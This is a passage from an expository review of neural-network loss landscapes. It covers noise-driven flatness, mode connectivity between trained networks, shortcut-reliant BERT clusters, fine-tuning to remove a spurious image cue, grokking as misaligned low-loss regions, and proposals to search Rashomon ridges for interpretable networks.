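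Other kinds of noise lower other quantities. Li, Wang and Arora find that noise of equal strength in all directions lowers the logarithm of the product of the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues, which matches ln g(y) in the toy model. This noise also moves the network randomly along the manifold, so it can occasionally carry the network across an entropic barrier. Label noise cannot do this in the small-step limit, because its strength in each direction is proportional to the curvature. It therefore has no component along the manifold and causes only the steady drift towards lower trace.

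Damian, Ma and Lee (2021) point out in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* that minibatch SGD remains stuck at any minimum where the training error is exactly zero. Each example's gradient is zero there, so every batch's gradient is also zero and the minibatch noise disappears. A network can therefore stay put either because noise pushes it back to a flat region or because there is no noise left to move it.

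The measure of sharpness that training reduces depends on the optimiser. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025) proves that, with label noise, Adam lowers the sum of the square roots of the Hessian's diagonal entries, whereas SGD lowers the trace. Suppose one minimum has diagonal entries 3 and 0, and another on the same manifold has 1 and 1. SGD favours the second because its trace is lower (2 against 3), while Adam favours the first because its sum of square roots is lower (1.73 against 2).

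### Evidence from language models

Language models can't fit their training text exactly, so minibatch noise persists, much as it would with label noise. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) prove in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that standard minibatch noise favours flatter minima in language models, even among minima with equal pre-training loss.

The most recent experiments vary the noise directly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models with 170 million parameters for 20,480 steps, using AdamW and batches of 0.49 to 7.8 million tokens. Small batches led to wider basins and large batches to deeper ones. In their theory, the probability of ending in a basin is proportional to exp(−F/T), where

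F = L + (T/2) ln det H

and det H is the product of the Hessian eigenvalues. This is the toy model's effective loss with many steep directions.

The theory predicts that the learning rate η and batch size B matter only through their ratio, η/B. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this for the late phase of training. Dividing the learning rate by 16, multiplying the batch size by 16, or dividing the learning rate by 4 while multiplying the batch size by 4 gave nearly identical loss curves. Dividing the learning rate by 4 alone gave a different curve.

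These results support the role of temperature, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether curvature confines a network on a low-loss path. They compared basin widths along a random direction, not along a path to another network. The runs with the largest batches were also trained on 16 times as much text as those with the smallest, which alone could explain their lower loss. The formula also requires all Hessian eigenvalues to be positive, while those measured in language models include many negative ones.

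Liu, Liu and colleagues tested directly for the entropic force in GPT-2 small. Without such a force, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps should lead to about the same place on the valley floor. They compared rates of 0.0003, 0.0006 and 0.0012, ending every run at the same rate so that noise contributed equally to the final loss. Runs with the same sum of learning rates over all steps reached nearly the same validation loss, and the smaller rates did slightly better. The force along the training path was therefore close to zero or slightly opposed to progress, though they tested only early training.

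Their measurements also allow a rough estimate of how large an entropic barrier could be. In the toy model, the barrier equals the loss added by noise times the logarithm of the factor by which curvature rises. In GPT-2 small, noise raised the loss by about 110 times the learning rate, or 0.066 at a learning rate of 0.0006. If the curvature doubled in every steep direction along a path, the entropic barrier would be 0.066 × ln 2, or about 0.046. Zhang and colleagues found loss barriers of similar size between aligned GPT-2 models trained with the same optimiser.

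Zhang and colleagues did not address whether the curvature rises that much on such paths. They measured the singular values of the weight matrices, which are the factors by which a matrix stretches different directions. The distribution of these values stayed the same along paths between two AdamW models or two Muon models, and changed smoothly along paths from an AdamW model to a Muon model. Each optimiser thus settles in its own part of a region that low-loss paths connect. We would expect this if the optimiser's noise determines where training settles, but the limits that weight decay sets for each optimiser could produce the same pattern without any entropic barrier.

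## How networks on the same low-loss path differ in behaviour

An ensemble of networks helps only if they make different mistakes. Garipov and colleagues used this to test whether the networks on a low-loss curve all compute the same function. On a curve between two ResNet-164 networks trained independently on CIFAR-100, they averaged the predictions of the network at one end with those of the network a fraction t of the way along. The pair's test error began to fall at t ≈ 0.1, and from t = 0.4 onwards it was as low as that of an ensemble of the two endpoints. If moving along the curve had only rescaled or reordered the first network's neurons, the pair would have done no better than one network.

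Low error limits how often two networks can disagree. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, they can disagree on at most a fraction e₁ + e₂ of the examples, because both are right on the rest. Networks that classify every training image correctly therefore agree on all of them. But these ResNets misclassify about 24% of test images, so two of them could disagree on up to about 48%.

Networks that don't fit their training data perfectly can also differ in which training examples they get right. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies groups of networks whose weighted averages also perform well. Even within one group, the networks shared only a fraction of their correct training predictions.

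Fewer studies have examined how quickly predictions change along a path. In a small CIFAR-10 network, Fort and Jastrzebski found that the predicted labels changed steadily up to the middle of the path and then stayed the same, which fits the ensemble result. Small steps away from a single network change its predictions much less. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, sampled networks around one trained solution in four ways, including random directions and dropout. At the same accuracy, these samples disagreed with the original less than independently trained networks did, and the gap was wider for harder datasets and stronger networks.

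Garipov and colleagues used their result to develop Fast Geometric Ensembling, which builds ensembles with little compute and without finding a path. It continues training from one finished network, raises and lowers the learning rate in short cycles, and saves a copy whenever the rate is lowest. On ImageNet, five epochs of this reduced the error of a pretrained ResNet-50 by 0.56 percentage points.

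### Barriers between language classifiers

Ensembling two networks can show that they make different mistakes, but not why. The reasons are easier to find in language tasks, because researchers can write test sentences that expose a particular shortcut.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict whether one sentence implies another, using the MNLI dataset. On average, two copies agreed on 93.1% of ordinary test examples. They differed far more on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed so that shortcuts give wrong answers. For example, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words, so a model that only compares words will wrongly predict that one implies the other.

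Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the five copies that did best on such word-overlap pairs and the five that did worst. They measured the loss on ordinary MNLI validation data along straight lines between these ten copies, and found substantial barriers only on lines between the two groups. The copies had all started from the same pretrained weights, and their training differed only in the order of the examples and the initial weights of the final layer.

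Juneja and colleagues sorted all the copies into clusters using the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two networks. It can detect a ridge that the ordinary barrier misses. Suppose the loss along a line goes from 0.2 to 0, back to 0.2, to 0 again and back to 0.2. The ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the endpoints, but the convexity gap is 0.2 because of the ridge between the two dips.

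A network's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy better than the sharpness of its minimum did. Both clusters used shortcuts. Networks in the smaller one treated sentences as unordered sets of words, while those in the larger one tended to rely on shared phrases. A task on recognising duplicate questions also produced two clusters. As fine-tuning on that task continued, some networks near the edge of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, but those near its centre moved further in, so longer training would not have corrected most of the smaller cluster's networks.

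Juneja and colleagues measured loss only along straight lines, so a curved low-loss path may well connect the clusters they describe as separate basins. Differences in neuron order are unlikely to have caused the barriers, since the neurons within each attention head were already aligned according to a matching algorithm. The clusters also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary data, so they are not a strict example of networks with equal loss but different behaviour.

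*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports a related pattern: the larger the barrier between two trained networks, the more their internal representations tend to differ.

### Which attributes a network relies on

A small example shows how behaviour can change along a path of zero training loss. Suppose each training example has two inputs, x₁ for an object's shape and x₂ for its background. Both are 1 or −1 and always equal the answer y. A linear network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and half the squared error as its loss has training loss

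½(w₁ + w₂ − 1)²,

which is zero on the whole line w₁ + w₂ = 1. At (1, 0) the network uses only the shape, and at (0, 1) only the background. Now let the background vary at random while the answer still matches the shape. At the point (1 − s, s), the average loss on this new data is s², so it rises from 0 to 1 along the line while the training loss stays at zero.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, turn this idea into a definition. They assume that independent attributes z₁, …, z_m, such as shape and background, generate each input. A network is invariant to attribute i if giving that attribute a random value α leaves its average loss unchanged:

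L(data) = E_α[L(data with zᵢ = α)].

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same attributes. In the example, (1, 0) is invariant to the background and (0, 1) to the shape, so they are dissimilar. Every point strictly between them is invariant to neither, so (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) count as similar although they behave very differently. The definition also depends on which attributes one chooses to list.

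Lubana and colleagues added artificial cues to standard image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the cue was a 3-by-3-pixel box whose position depended on the correct class. Networks learn such an easy cue before they learn to recognise the objects. The researchers trained one network on images with the box and another on images without it. To find out what each network relied on, they tested both on images with the box, without it, with the box in a random position, and with the box kept but the picture behind it replaced. Moving the box sharply reduced the accuracy of the network trained with it but made no difference to the other network.

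Both networks did well on images with the box, and a quadratic curve connected them without a loss barrier. A straight line did not, even after the neurons were reordered. The two networks respond differently to the altered images, so the response must change somewhere along the curve. Loss can therefore stay low along a curve even when what the network relies on changes completely.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier on the straight line between two networks always indicates that they are mechanistically dissimilar, once all architectural symmetries are accounted for. They prove this only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data. Mechanistically dissimilar networks can also have no barrier on the straight line between them, as Lubana and colleagues acknowledge and the linear example shows.

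The conjecture is hard to test in larger networks. Large loss barriers remain between two ResNets of ordinary width after neuron matching, even when both were trained in the same way on the same data. Either the two networks rely on different attributes or a better alignment exists, and there are too many possible alignments to try them all.

### Fine-tuning across a barrier

The conjecture may explain why fine-tuning often fails to remove unwanted behaviour. Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with the box and then fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually remained linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier separated the two networks, and the fine-tuned one no longer relied on the box. If the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training,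 even a small learning rate produced a barrier, because the network had learned nothing else about the images that it could reuse.

A large learning rate also destroys much of what the network learned before, which matters when clean images are scarce. Their method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, uses 2,500 clean images and tries to create a barrier without starting over. It minimises the sum of three terms:

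1. The ordinary classification loss on the clean images.
2. A barrier term, E_t|1 − L(γ(t))|, where γ is the straight line to the original network, t is usually near the middle and L is the loss on images with the cue. It pushes the loss on the line towards 1.
3. An invariance term, which penalises differences between the average internal representations of a class with and without the cue.

The table gives test accuracies, in per cent, for ResNet-18 networks originally trained on CIFAR-10 images, 80% of which had the box. A network that ignores the box should score the same in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, where only the box indicates the class.

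| Fine-tuning method | No box | Box | Random box | Random picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.001 | 69.9 | 98.4 | 15.7 | 90.9 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| Last layer only | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| Connectivity-based | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| Same, without barrier term | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| Same, without invariance term | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |

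The full method almost entirely removed the reliance on the box. It also kept most of the benefit of the earlier training, since a network trained from scratch on the same 2,500 images reached only 47.5%.

On CIFAR-10, the invariance term alone achieved much of the improvement, and the barrier term was not essential. The barrier term mattered far more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a random picture was 95.1% without it and 27.9% with the full method. Even the full method only reduced the reliance on the cue there, since accuracy was 69.3% with the cue and 34.6% without the cue.

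A barrier also doesn't determine what the network will use instead. In a third dataset, the cue was a clothing image attached to each picture. Without the invariance term, adding the correct cue lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 20.1%, because the network had learned not to predict the class the cue indicated.

### Training and validation regions in grokking

Each dataset defines its own low-loss region, so a network can be inside the region for its training data but outside the one for its validation data, which it never trains on. In grokking, a network's validation accuracy rises only long after the network has fitted its training data. Researchers at OpenAI first reported this in small transformers that learned tasks such as adding two numbers modulo 97, where 60 + 50 gives 13. The researchers used a random half of the 97² = 9,409 possible sums as training data.

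In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) used their layer-wise method to connect independently trained networks on this task. Loss along the path stayed below 0.0015 and accuracy above 99.85%, with little variation over ten repeats. They conjecture that the region below this loss is connected. The conjecture is about the complete addition table, so it covers networks that have learned to add, not those that have only memorised the training half.

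Their explanation of grokking is that the training and validation regions overlap only partly. Training first brings the network into the training region and may later take it into the overlap. In the shape-and-background example, the training region is a strip around the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, while the region for data with random backgrounds is a disc around (1, 0). A network that enters the strip at (½, ½) has zero training loss but a loss of ¼ on the new data. Weight decay would keep it near there, since (½, ½) is the point on the line closest to the origin, so continued training doesn't always lead to the overlap.

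Tian and colleagues constructed a case in which grokking doesn't occur. Since a + b = b + a, they always put the sums (a, b) and (b, a) in the same half of the data. The training set size and all the settings were unchanged, but validation accuracy stayed low in all ten repeats. Grokking gradually returned as they reduced the share of pairs kept together from 100% towards 70%. A random split keeps about 50% of pairs together.

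A simpler description of this result is that the network may have had too little information. If we count (a, b) and (b, a) as one sum, a random half of the table covers about 75% of the distinct sums, while the symmetric split covers only 50%. Tian and colleagues themselves interpret the result as a lack of effective information in the training set. The experiment is good evidence that the number of training examples alone doesn't determine whether grokking occurs, but weaker evidence for their geometric account.

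Grokking also implies, by definition, some misalignment between the regions of low training loss and low validation loss, because the network reaches the first before the second. It is harder to explain what moves the network into their overlap. Tian and colleagues point out that cross-entropy keeps falling after training accuracy reaches 100%, so the gradient can keep moving the network. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) instead attributes the movement to the weights shrinking along the set of zero-loss solutions. Close to that set, the loss gradient is almost perpendicular to it, so weight decay can determine the direction of the slow movement along it.

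Tian and colleagues also predict that more data aligns the two regions and eliminates grokking. They tested this on powers modulo 1,997, training on increasingly large parts of the table with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Runs that only memorised disappeared as the data grew, and more runs learned the training and validation examples together. But no run showed grokking at any data size, so the experiment could not test whether more data eliminates it.

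### Searching for a more interpretable network

If many equally good networks form one connected set, some of them may be easier to understand than the one training produced. Statisticians call the collection of near-optimal models the Rashomon set. *Why are there many equally good models?* (2026) cites the argument that when this set is large, it probably contains some simple, interpretable or fair models.

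In 2022, a group of AI-alignment researchers proposed searching for such networks by moving along the connected set, or "Rashomon ridge". One way to do this is to find a network in which all of some neuron's outgoing weights are zero, remove that neuron and repeat. In the linear network with two hidden units, for example, we can move along the minima until a₂ = b₂ = 0 and then delete the second unit. The search stops there, because removing the remaining unit would change the function.

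There seems to be plenty of room for such a search. In a ReLU network with layers of 64 neurons, Lanzillotta and Hofmann found directions in which the weights could typically move about 300 times as far as in a generic direction before the outputs on the data changed noticeably.

Critics replied that the set need not be connected, as the XOR network without a spare neuron shows. The proposal applies only to sufficiently overparametrised networks, and one critic doubted that advanced AI systems would be large enough relative to the real-world tasks they learn. Most theorems on connected minima do little to resolve this doubt because they require very wide networks.

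A related proposal, *Finding Skeletons on Rashomon Ridge*, goes further and suggests that all networks on a ridge share the same essential parts, their "skeleton". It argues that small changes at constant loss can't replace a network's internal mechanisms. To test this, the researchers trained two networks on CIFAR-10, used a penalty to shrink unimportant weights and deleted the smallest ones. They then compared the networks' outputs on handwritten digits, which neither had trained on. Pruning did not make the outputs clearly more alike. This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the project lasted only a week and a half and similarity on unfamiliar images is an indirect measure of shared mechanisms.

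The stronger objection is that a network can build a second mechanism in unused neurons and then gradually shift its output from the old mechanism to the new one. The researchers replied that an optimal network would have no unused second mechanism, since using it would lower the loss further. That reply fails when both mechanisms already fit the training data exactly, because no combination of them can reduce the loss below zero. The curves between networks with and without the box cue are also experimental evidence that what a network relies on can change along a low-loss path.

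Even if the search worked, a simpler network found at the far end of a path would not necessarily explain the original, because the two may use different attributes. The simpler network could still replace the original, but equal training loss would not show whether it relies on a cue like the box. Finding out requires testing it on examples where the cue and the correct answer no longer agree.
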